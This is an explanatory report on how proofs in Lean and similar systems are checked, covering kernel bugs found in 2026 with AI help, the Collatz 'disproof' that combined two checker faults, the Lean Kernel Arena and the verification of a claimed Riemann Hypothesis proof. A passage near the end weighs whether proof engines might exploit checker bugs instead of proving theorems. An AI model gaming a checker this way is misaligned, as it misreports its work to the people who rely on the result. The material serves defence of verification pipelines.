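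But Breitner's own work suggests that Paulson may be right about what is possible. In August 2026 he released a tool, `lean-inductive-models`, that can construct any Lean inductive type from a fixed set of five basic ones. It proves the rules for the new type as ordinary Lean theorems, so a mistake in the tool would produce a proof that fails to check. Types built this way are less convenient to use and probably slower, because a proof has to cite the theorem for a rule each time it uses that rule, whereas Lean's kernel applies its built-in rules automatically as it calculates.

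### What a line count leaves out

People often compare kernels by length. Peano Lab's checker has 234 lines and a design limit of roughly 300, but it handles only arithmetic. A reader in the Hacker News discussion put HOL Light's kernel at about 500 lines, all in one file. Nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust, has fewer than 5,000. Lean's official kernel fills a directory of C++ files, and Rocq's is also large because it evaluates recursive functions itself.

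These figures measure different things. An early guide, *A Preliminary User's Manual for Isabelle*, gives 4,300 lines for the core system and 500 to 1,100 for several of the logics that run on it, but advises taking the numbers "with a pinch of salt" because they include comments and even proofs. In an email exchange with Ringer, Paulson pointed to a single file as Isabelle's modern kernel, then added that the kernel really also includes everything loaded before that file, including code for syntax and for running tasks in parallel.

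A count of kernel lines also omits the software underneath. In April 2026, readers on Hacker News discussed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The runtime is part of the trusted base, but a kernel line count would not include the faulty code. A short program can also be harder to check by eye than a longer one with plain steps. A useful count for an auditor would cover every line where a bug could let a false theorem through, but few projects publish one.

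Weakening the logic is the surest way to shrink a checker. In Metamath, a proof system with a very simple format, the checker does little more than substitute expressions into earlier statements and compare the results. Even the laws of logic are entries in the database, so part of the trust moves from the program to the axioms, which a person still has to read. Proofs become longer because every step has to appear, but they need not be slow to check. One Hacker News user reported checking over 47,000 theorems in 6.35 seconds. The same user said that contributors routinely run checkers written by several people on every proposed change, which is practical only because each checker is easy to write.

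### Arithmetic, caches and compiled code

Simple arithmetic shows why kernels grow. Suppose a kernel has only two rules for addition: x + 0 = x, and adding the successor of y to x gives the successor of x + y. Proving 2 + 2 = 4 takes two uses of the successor rule and one of the zero rule. Proving 1000 + 1000 = 2000 takes 1,001 steps. If a user first proves the ordinary rules for adding digits as theorems, adding column by column cuts the proof to a few dozen steps and adds nothing to the trusted base. Alternatively, the kernel's developers can build in a routine for large numbers. The sum then takes one step, but every theorem that uses the routine depends on it being correct.

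Another shortcut is to cache earlier answers. Lean's kernel spends much of its time deciding whether two expressions are equal, so it stored successful comparisons in groups of equal expressions. According to Lean's release notes, this caching was unsound and the developers had to fix it.

The largest shortcut is *compiled evaluation*. To prove that 1,000,003 is prime, for example, somebody can write a function that tries every possible divisor, prove once that its answers are always correct, and then run it. With Lean's `decide` command, the kernel runs the function itself, one logical step at a time, which can be very slow. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the function into machine code, runs that and adds the answer as a new axiom, so the kernel never checks the calculation. The trusted base then also includes the compiler, the runtime and any hand-written fast versions of library functions.

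*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a fault in a low-level Lean function for extracting part of a string. The function has a logical definition for use in proofs and compiled code for execution. For a certain extreme input, the logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original string. One could therefore prove by ordinary reasoning that the result was empty, and by `native_decide` that it was not. The firm derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction.

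The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. About 90 minutes after the report, a developer opened a fix for the part that threatened memory safety, and another developer fixed the remaining mismatch within five days. Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault. Its inferences were valid, but it had been given two contradictory facts, one of them as an axiom. The fake theorem could be detected from its list of axioms, which contained the usual three and a fourth with `native_decide` in its name. An audit that permits only the usual three, such as the one in Comparator's sample configuration, would have rejected the proof.

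Compiled evaluation had caused trouble before. In October 2023, users on Lean Zulip (2023), the community's chat site, discussed a definition that could get random bytes from the computer as though it were an ordinary mathematical function, which must always give the same output for the same input. A developer blocked the example by hiding the definition of the type that represents the outside world.

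A better certificate sometimes makes `native_decide` unnecessary. Number theorists have known since the 1970s how to certify a prime with a short list of other numbers, which lets a checker confirm that it is prime with a modest number of multiplications. If the engine finds that list, the kernel can do the multiplications itself. When no short certificate is known, the operator has to choose between a long check and a larger trusted base. An operator who accepts `native_decide` should record the extra axiom in the ledger so that readers can find the affected entries when someone finds the next mismatch.

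### Checkers with proofs of their own

A checker is a program, so in principle someone can prove it sound. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it there. *Lean4Lean* adds that users can see how the checker handles a given expression, but concedes that there are reasons not to use Lean for a truly independent checker. Lean4lean can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Proving it correct has taken years, because Carneiro first has to establish general facts about Lean's logic. That part was still unfinished in the summer of 2026. By December, Breitner had heard rumours that an AI had completed it but that the work was not yet published.

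Breitner did not want to wait, because the 2026 kernel bugs had made the matter urgent. He thought he lacked the theory for a *verified* checker, one proven to be always right, so he tried to build a *verifying* one. As it ran, it would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic that people already trusted. Each proof it accepted would then have a second proof in the simpler logic, though this would show nothing about the checker in general.

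The simpler logic was set theory. On 30 July Breitner asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to modify nanoda so that every Lean expression e corresponded to a set [e]. When the checker simplified e to e′, it also had to prove that [e] and [e′] were the same set. When it found that e had type t, it had to prove that [e] was a member of [t]. A small LCF-style kernel inside the checker verified these proofs. Set theory has only one kind of equality, so the checker could replace any expression with an equal one anywhere, which Lean's own logic does not always allow.

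After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner concluded that it would never be fast enough. The set-theoretic statements were sometimes very large, and constructing them and substituting into them took a lot of extra work. The program also had to work out types again before each step that applied a function to an input. For example, replacing `(fun x => x + 1) 3`, the function that adds 1 applied to 3, with `3 + 1` requires the first part to be a function and the second to be a suitable input. In Lean's type system, both facts follow from the expression being well typed. In set theory, the checker may have established only that the whole expression denotes a member of some set, which implies neither fact. Breitner calls this extra work a "certification tax", because the checker presumably did not need it to reach the right answer, only to prove that the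 answer was right.

He abandoned the program and put the code online as a record. He says it still mattered because `lean-inductive-models` began as part of it. Reducing complicated inductive types to basic ones leaves much less for the author of a verified checker to prove. By November Breitner had a verified checker, con-leche, and Lean users turned to it when a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared.

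A proof that a checker is sound rests on assumptions. The theorem is roughly that if the checker accepts a file, the statement in that file is true in some mathematical model of Lean's logic. Somebody has to read the definitions of "accepts" and "true" as carefully as those in any other formal statement, and the model has to exist. Carneiro's earlier work, which *Lean4Lean* cites, showed that Lean is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent after adding any finite number of *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean cannot prove its own consistency.

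Some program also has to check the soundness proof. If that program is Lean's official kernel, a bug in it could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Running the proof through other checkers makes this less likely.

A soundness theorem about source code covers the running program only if the compiled code behaves as the source does, and Trail of Bits found a case in which Lean's compiled code did not. *Candle* (2025) describes a copy of HOL Light whose correctness theorem covers the machine code that runs. The theorem guarantees that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. It does not cover the hardware, and Candle cannot check Lean proofs.

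## Guarding against faults in the kernel

Most people who check a Lean or Rocq proof rely on a kernel that nobody has proved correct. For years this worked well, because soundness bugs rarely turned up. Breitner says that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and that people began to wonder whether a model asked for a proof might look for a bug instead.

A bug hunter usually wants a *proof of False*, a proposition that no consistent system can prove and from which anything follows.

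In March 2026 Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of False in Rocq, in Lean's official kernel and in two other Lean checkers, nanoda and lean4lean. The model found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in the official kernel. Stérin cautioned that the model had received more expert help with some targets than with others, so the counts can't be used to rank the systems by safety.

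In July, despite the official kernel's earlier clean result, Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a soundness bug in it. The developers released Lean 4.32.1 on the 22nd to fix it. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a hostile program could use the bug only while running in the same process as the kernel, where it shares the kernel's memory. Code in that position already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug gave an attacker nothing new. People who checked proofs with Comparator were safe. A more serious bug followed a few days later.

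### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the argument to a small proof of False and reported it. This removed any doubt that there was a fault, since a proof of False can have no other cause, whereas a surprising theorem about Collatz might conceivably be true. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes much of this chronology from the developers'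 account.

The bug arose because the kernel, when building a helper type for certain nested inductive types, dropped some of the arguments without checking that they were well formed. Ordinary Lean code would not have triggered it, because the software in front of the kernel does check those arguments. A program had to send the definition to the kernel directly. But the bad definition was part of the proof data, so it was still there when the proof was exported and read by a kernel in another process. According to Lean's release notes, the bug worked even through Comparator.

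Nanoda did check those arguments, but it had an unrelated fault. It did not verify a type name in steps that take one component out of a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported that fault, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar's proof combined the two faults by putting an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted where Lean's kernel never inspected it. The developers concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, provided users keep both programs up to date.

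It looks suspicious that two faults came to light so close together. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner hypothesizes that models strong enough to find this kind of bug had just become available. If the model did use the report, attackers can also learn where to look from a published fix while other people are still running the old version.

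Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is "not really an independent implementation" and probably shares some of the original's bugs.

### Why two checkers may not multiply the protection

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes the usual argument for a second checker, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Suppose that two checkers each wrongly accept one invalid proof in a thousand. If their faults are independent, both accept the same invalid proof one time in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). If their faults are linked, and the second checker accepts one in ten of the invalid proofs that the first wrongly accepts, both accept the same invalid proof one time in 10,000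 (1/1,000 × 1/10). That is a hundred times the rate with independent faults, but still a tenth of the rate with one checker.

Both figures assume that invalid proofs arrive at random. But a search aimed at the checkers can keep whatever succeeds and build on it. At these error rates, it takes about 1,000 attempts to find a trick that gets past the first checker and another 1,000 for the second. If both tricks fit into one proof, the search succeeds after about 2,000 attempts instead of a million. A third checker with the same error rate would then add about 1,000 attempts, whereas if the checkers' errors were independent, it would multiply the number of attempts by 1,000.

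The tricks won't always work together, since each also has to get past the other checker. They did in the Collatz case because one checker ignored the expression that fooled the other.

However many attempts the engine makes, a search like this can get a false proof accepted only if every checker has an unfixed fault that the search can find. Suppose, for illustration, that each checker has a one-in-five chance of containing a usable fault on a given day. If the faults are independent, two checkers would both be vulnerable one day in 25, and three would all be vulnerable one day in 125. So extra checkers still help, but much less than the one-in-a-million figure suggests.

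Independence itself is also doubtful. The bugs that Lean's developers fixed in July and August affected other checkers in quite different ways:

| Fault on the official side | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments in nested types (the Collatz case) | Made the check, but an older version had another fault | Same fault |
| Faulty test for whether an expression is a proposition | Accepted the false proof too | Developers believe it lacks the fault |
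| Unsound cache of earlier comparisons | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
| Memory corruption in Lean's runtime | Unaffected | Exposed in principle, since it runs on that runtime |

The second row is the biggest problem for anyone relying on independent checkers. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately in Rust, yet according to Lean's August release notes, it accepted the same bogus proof as the official kernel. Lean4lean, the port, apparently would not have. A shared ancestor is a good reason to expect shared bugs, but separately written checkers can have them too, because anyone writing a compatible checker has to match the official kernel on many small details and may copy a wrong one.

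The cache bug is stronger evidence for the value of a second checker. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported it using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits. Nanoda rejected both, and so did Breitner's tool for rebuilding inductive types from simpler ones.

Checkers can also depend on the same underlying software. The runtime fault in the last row involved a 32-bit counter that could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. An attacker could use the resulting memory corruption to prove False. The same release also addressed a problem with GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Old versions of GMP, including one that Lean's portable Linux builds had been using, could make Lean give wrong answers in rare cases. Two checkers by different authors would not protect against such an error if both called the same faulty library.

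### Defences in the order a proof meets them

The first defence is to build an untrusted file in a sandbox, as Comparator does. On Lean Zulip in May 2025, Jason Rute said he wanted a checker for hostile submissions that people would feel reasonably safe using for AI-generated proofs, prize competitions and gigantic libraries. He wanted its developers to treat any bypass as seriously as a kernel bug, even if the fault was technically elsewhere. He advised "extra paranoid users" to add several external checkers.

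After the build, the operator exports the proof as plain data and has a kernel check it in a separate process, so a program hidden in the submission cannot access that kernel's memory. Lean's release of 10 August gives a rough idea of how much protection this provides. Its notes list five soundness faults, along with one possible fault and several precautionary changes. Three of the five did not affect people who used Comparator. The other two, including the Collatz bug, could survive the export, and for those the notes recommend also using an external checker such as nanoda.

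Several checkers can then read the same export. For Lean, running three of them on all of Mathlib now takes a little over an hour of processor time: about 34 minutes for the official kernel, 16 for nanoda and 17 for the verified checker con-leche. It makes sense to choose programs by different authors, in different languages and on different runtimes. Con-leche, for example, is written in Lean and depends on Lean's runtime, which nanoda does not use.

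Extra checkers don't replace the axiom audit, because every checker takes the axioms as given. Another kernel would not have stopped Trail of Bits' fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs checkers on the same set of tests. In late November 2026 it had 36 checkers, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX. Its tests included 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject and 150 valid ones that it should accept. Another 30 tests were corner cases with no expected answer.

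A checker can accept a proof, reject it (exit code 1) or decline it (exit code 2). Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "always-decline"* describes a control program that returns code 2 for every input, so that the organisers can confirm that their software counts declines properly. The Arena also counts a crash or a timeout as a decline.

Declines don't affect a checker's correctness score. The ranking orders checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accepted, then by how many valid ones they rejected, and only later by speed and declines. This gives authors a reason to make their checkers decline anything they can't handle. Evmlean, a checker that runs on the Ethereum blockchain's virtual machine, gave no wrong answers but declined 55 of the 247 tests that have a right answer. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"* explains that the checker declines when it runs out of resources, so that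 a shortage of memory does not cause a false verdict.

Many tests reproduce past bugs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* is a proof of False that nanoda once accepted. Nanoda was supposed to compare the recursion rules in the exported file with rules it derived itself, but it compared the file's rules with themselves, so they always matched. Nanoda's author fixed the bug, and the Arena now runs the test on every checker.

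In the November table, 27 of the 36 checkers had accepted no invalid proofs, among them the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche. This is encouraging, but the tests are public, and authors can fix their programs until they pass. A perfect score shows that a checker avoids the mistakes people have already found. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes another checker as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", yet the table shows that it accepted two invalid proofs.

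The table also allows a rough test of whether the checkers err independently. Six checkers wrongly accepted the same invalid proof, a trap involving nested types. Those six accepted 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 of the suite's 97 invalid proofs. If each checker's errors had fallen on the tests at random, the chance that all six would err on the same test would be 97 × (2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6) / 97⁶, or about one in six million.

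The errors were clearly not distributed at random. Some of these programs seem to be related, judging by names such as nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran, and some traps are harder to avoid than others. The calculation shows how badly the independence assumption can fail when the inputs are chosen to be difficult, as an attacker's would be. It doesn't measure how often two mature checkers would fail together on ordinary proofs.

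### When checkers disagree

In a June 2026 talk, Lean's developers said that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. But someone has to investigate these disagreements, and the operator should decide how before the first one happens.

Majority voting among kernels is unsafe. With the August bug in the test for propositions, a panel of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean would probably have accepted a false proof by two votes to one.

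Rejecting a proof whenever any checker rejects it can also give the wrong result. One test that the Arena marks as valid is a 1.5 GB file called navier-stokes-euler. The official kernel and nanoda accept it, lean4lean rejects it, and kiota, a newer checker, declines it, as Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* also records. If the Arena's expected answer is right, this rule would throw out a correct proof. Lean4lean is sensitive to the version of Lean that its developers built it against, which may explain the rejection.

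The safer rule is to hold the result if any checker rejects it, however many accept it, and to release it only when someone has traced the disagreement to a particular step. Gopinathan's reduction of the Collatz proof is a good model because a file of a few lines is much easier to argue about than a repository. A decline should count as neither acceptance nor rejection. If two of three checkers decline, only one has checked the proof, and the record should show that.

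Sometimes the investigation will find no bug. In one of the Arena's corner cases, 11 checkers accept, 24 reject and one declines. The released version of the official kernel rejects the file, while a later test version accepts it. The Arena treats either answer as acceptable because nobody knows how to use such cases to prove a false theorem. An operator therefore has to specify the one kernel version that must accept a result. Otherwise, a harmless difference could hold up a result indefinitely.

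Three different AI agents built three checkers for the chip design in Hickey's *AI with Authority*, covering the chain from the specification to the finished circuit. Lean's kernel checked the first link, from the specification to the generated design files. No general tool could import hardware code into Lean, so other links relied on SAT-based tests of whether two descriptions of a circuit behave identically. The checkers disagreed twice, and the project reconciled them at the level of individual bytes and recorded both disagreements in its ledger.

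Unlike three kernels run on one proof, these checkers covered different links, so none could have replaced another. Their byte-level agreement shows that they handle the same data, not that each checks it correctly. The agents were all Claude models, so they may have shared misunderstandings that three separate human teams would not. Hickey's written rules partly address this. An agent may not own the tools that audit its work, a second agent must verify each finished piece, and every test must be capable of failing. The last rule would have helped with nanoda's old bug, in which a check compared a list with itself and so could never fail.

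### Whether engines look for bugs unprompted

Training an engine to get proofs accepted could, in principle, lead it to exploit the checker when the real proof is too hard. Breitner regards this worry as theoretical so far. In December 2026 he wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to, "only publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky.

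The cases with a known history mostly fit his account. Selsam and Hulin reported bugs they had found with AI help, and Trail of Bits found the string-handling fault while trying out a new code-review skill with GPT-5.6. Kumar also had AI help, but that alone does not show that a model chose to cheat.

Breitner works on Lean and follows these reports closely, so his statement is decent evidence that such behaviour is not both common and obvious. But he can only count the attempts that someone noticed. A successful exploit would look like any other accepted proof until another checker rejected it or a reader doubted the theorem. Readers were certain to doubt a disproof of the Collatz conjecture within days, but they might never doubt a false lemma about some company's software, so an operator should send routine results through the second checker too.

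## One large check from start to finish: the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the complex numbers at which the function equals zero. The negative even numbers are zeros, and Riemann conjectured that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. This would limit how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate.

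Alpöge released a four-page note and a Lean library, but no paper containing the proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the library's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, split into 14 compressed archives. Several outlets also repeated a figure of 250,000 pages. That figure is less reliable, because IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge apologised for a joke about it.

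Nobody could accept this proof on its producer's word. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reported that Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". His employer had made its stock market debut the day before, and Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported that he acknowledged people could view the timing cynically. Yet within about a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

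### Buzzard's four questions

The joint statement used four criteria that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published on his blog eight days before the announcement, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He phrased them as questions to ask about any Lean repository, especially one that an AI system wrote. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists all four:

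1. Is the statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a fault in Lean?

Buzzard was responding to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October. About 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper could easily assume that a kernel has checked the main result.

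*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log of the checks Sutherland ran at MIT. Most had finished by 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement.

### A statement that was already in the library

Mathlib already contained a definition named `RiemannHypothesis`, which Sutherland reproduces in the log. It defines the hypothesis as the claim that a complex number s has real part 1/2 whenever the zeta function is zero at s, s is not a negative even number, and s is not 1. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a Lean function has to return something for every input.

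Short statements can still be wrong. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. The Riemann statement was safer because Alpöge did not write it, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it before he needed it. It is also not vacuous, because trillions of known zeros meet all three of its conditions. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* mentions a 2021 paper in which Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed that these zeros lie on the line.

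Many other famous problems have no such existing definition. According to Buzzard, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. In the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of them carefully. A kernel could accept a proof of either result just as it could Alpöge's, but people would have to read much more to know what had been proved.

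HeadTopics reports that Sutherland also tested whether the new proof could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Some known equivalents are about whole numbers and do not mention the zeta function, so deriving one of them would be evidence that Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly.

Alpöge's main file contains four more theorems, including the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Sutherland's checks cover all five theorems, but the joint statement of 21 November confirms only that the Riemann Hypothesis is stated correctly in Lean, so the other four have had less expert review. Hindustan Times was mistaken about the Riemann Hypothesis when it wrote some days later that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the Lean statement was the real problem.

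### Compiling the library and matching the theorem

Few mathematicians own a computer that can compile a library of this size. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile an earlier Anthropic project, a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He succeeded only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, so his check depended on a computer provided by the proof's producer.

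Alpöge's library did not have this problem. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules without errors by 16:43 UTC, and by the next day dozens of people had reported compiling the code and getting the same export. Sutherland also checked that 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from its dependencies matched the official copies byte for byte. Without this check, an altered Mathlib that defined the zeta function as something easier could have gone unnoticed.

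The main theorem has the type `RiemannHypothesis`, but a library can define its own object with that name. The community therefore wrote a separate challenge file that imports only Mathlib and gives the five statements with `sorry` in place of proofs. Sutherland exported this file and got the same digest as a copy that a project on GitHub had built. Comparator and an independent program, con-leche in its `--compare` mode, both found that the library proves Mathlib's statement.

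The exported challenge is 351 MB, and the exported proof is 61.6 GB, or 7.7 GB compressed. Con-leche accepted 51,692 declarations in the challenge and 1,468,418 in the proof. Readers can learn what the theorem states without reading the extra 1.4 million declarations.

### What the checkers did

Sutherland audited the axioms first and found that all five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that nothing outside Lean's core declares an axiom. The library was built with Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the string fault that September's fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem exploited. But the fake proof's axiom list included an extra axiom, and this audit found none.

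Sutherland then ran several checkers, with these results by 22:05 UTC:

| Checker | What it read | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, through `leanchecker` | Compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187 | About 18:17 |
| nanoda | Export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | 19:05 |
| con-leche, latest version | Export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, built with Lean 4.33.1 | Compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187, five of them after a rerun | About 21:55 |
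| Official kernel, ordinary and hardened versions | Export | No verdict yet | Still running |
| Comparator, full run | Both exports | Statements and axioms passed, kernels unfinished | Still running |

The hardened version guards against the kind of memory fault that Lean's developers had to fix in August. If memory becomes corrupted, it stops instead of silently giving a wrong answer (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Both versions of the official kernel took much longer than nanoda and con-leche because they use a single thread.

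The official kernel had already accepted every compiled module that afternoon, so the unfinished run was a second check of the same proof. It was still useful because hostile code in the Lean source cannot affect a checker that reads only the export. However, nanoda and con-leche both depended on `lean4export`, the program that wrote the export. A fault in that program could have made both give wrong results, but it could not have affected the two checkers that read the compiled modules.

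The joint statement appeared at 13:55 UTC on 21 November and lists the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, Sutherland's own replay with the official kernel and his end-to-end run were still going when he updated the log on 22 November, so somebody else's run apparently finished first. Xataka reports that all the kernels accepted the proof, but gives no finishing time for Sutherland's two runs.

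### Three results that were not acceptances

Lean 4.36.0 came with copies of con-leche and con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche. Both copies declined this proof, which means they stopped without checking it and did not find an error, because it uses one *reflexive* inductive type that they did not support. In a reflexive type, one way of building a member takes a function that returns members of the type. An example is a tree in which each node has a separate branch for every whole number.

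The latest con-leche did support the type and accepted the proof. By the next day the joint statement also listed con-ron among the checkers that had accepted it, presumably in a newer version. Sutherland's log records the exact version of con-leche's source code, so anyone who objects to replacing a checker that declines a proof with one that accepts it can look up what had changed. He also ran the program in its `--verified` mode. If con-leche's soundness theorem covers the new version, supporting another type should not let it accept a false proof.

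An earlier run with the copy of lean4lean in Lean 4.36.0 failed with an unknown constant error because that copy could not read the core library of Lean 4.33. Sutherland recorded the result as "not applicable". He then built lean4lean with Lean 4.33.1, the version the proof uses, and that build could read the files.

That copy accepted 175,182 modules with its normal settings. The other five reached its step limit, which stops the program from running indefinitely. All five contained calculations that the author had told Lean to carry out in the kernel. Sutherland raised the limit, and they passed. The limit only controls how many steps the checker can take, so raising it doesn't make any invalid step acceptable.

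No checker rejected any part of the proof, so a rule that holds a result after a single rejection would not have held this one. If Sutherland had recorded only "pass" and "fail", a reader might have concluded that two verified checkers had found an error. Omitting the declined runs from the log would have hidden that the checkers in the current Lean release could not handle the proof.

### What an outsider still has to trust

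Claude was also involved in checking the proof. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to de Moura, Claude also wrote con-leche and its soundness proof, under heavy supervision by Breitner. Con-leche's verdict still has value because Lean's official kernel checked the soundness proof. But for anyone worried about a shared blind spot, nanoda's verdict deserves more weight because nanoda has a different author.

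The people who certified the result also have an interest in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities issued a single statement, endorsed by the organisation that develops Lean, although Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* described them as two independent groups. But their word matters less than usual because others can repeat the work.

Anyone repeating the check can download the export and skip the compilation. Sutherland gives the commands and says the full Comparator run needs roughly 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space. Con-leche alone needs about 50 GB of memory, which is too much for most laptops but within reach of many university departments. De Moura says the present method of external checking does not scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines. He wants a more compact export format and checkers that can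 recheck only what has changed.

### What the record leaves out

Sutherland published SHA-256 digests of both exports and of every compiled module. If someone alters a byte of either export, its digest will no longer match. But the digests are on the same website as the files, so whoever controls the site could replace both without a newcomer noticing. Anyone who saved the original digest could detect the change, and so could the dozens of people who had built the same export.

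Neither the joint statement nor Sutherland's summary mentions entering the results in a tamper-evident log. The joint statement links to its source in a Git repository, where each saved version includes a digest of the one before. Anyone with an older copy of the repository could therefore spot a rewritten history, which gives the statement's wording some protection. This does not protect Sutherland's results, which he updated on an ordinary web page.

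The search for the proof is less well documented than the check, though Anthropic did publish an earlier failure. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Claude tried more than 600 lines of attack in late July without proving or disproving the hypothesis. Anthropic reported this on 10 August in a preprint and a blog post because the attempt had led to progress on a related problem. An unsuccessful run without such progress might never have become public.

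Alpöge's note gives a timeline of the successful search. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), it lists mathematical steps in October and November and ends with "GRH", for the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, on 16 November. The press accounts of the note include no count of failed runs. A count wouldn't affect whether the theorem is true, but someone deciding whether to use the same engine on another problem would want to know how often it fails and how much computing each attempt takes.

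### Reception and the Clay prize

Mathematicians have mostly questioned the proof's value to them rather than its correctness. Xataka reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of something odd was "approximately zero". James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence at 98 or 99%, according to Hindustan Times. The twelve referees of Thomas Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture were about as confident after four years of work.

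Maynard also told reporters that he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and said that no human fully understands it yet. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University calls the computer "way pickier than I am" and expects the argument to satisfy him too once he has worked through it. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP that he expected people to find simpler proofs.

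Eugenia Cheng goes further in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, comparing the achievement to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. Her objection applies even if the proof has no faults. If the purpose of mathematics is to understand why something is true, a kernel's acceptance leaves most of the work undone. Someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true, perhaps because an earlier theorem assumes it, can use the result now.

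The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, remain published for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. In early December the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". IBTimes Australia says any award must wait until formal verification is complete, but does not explain what the institute would count as complete.

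Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explaining the methods in the proof, and Alpöge says he plans to write the proof up properly. The two-year wait begins only with publication, which may require a readable version.

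## Recording what was proved, refuted or left undecided

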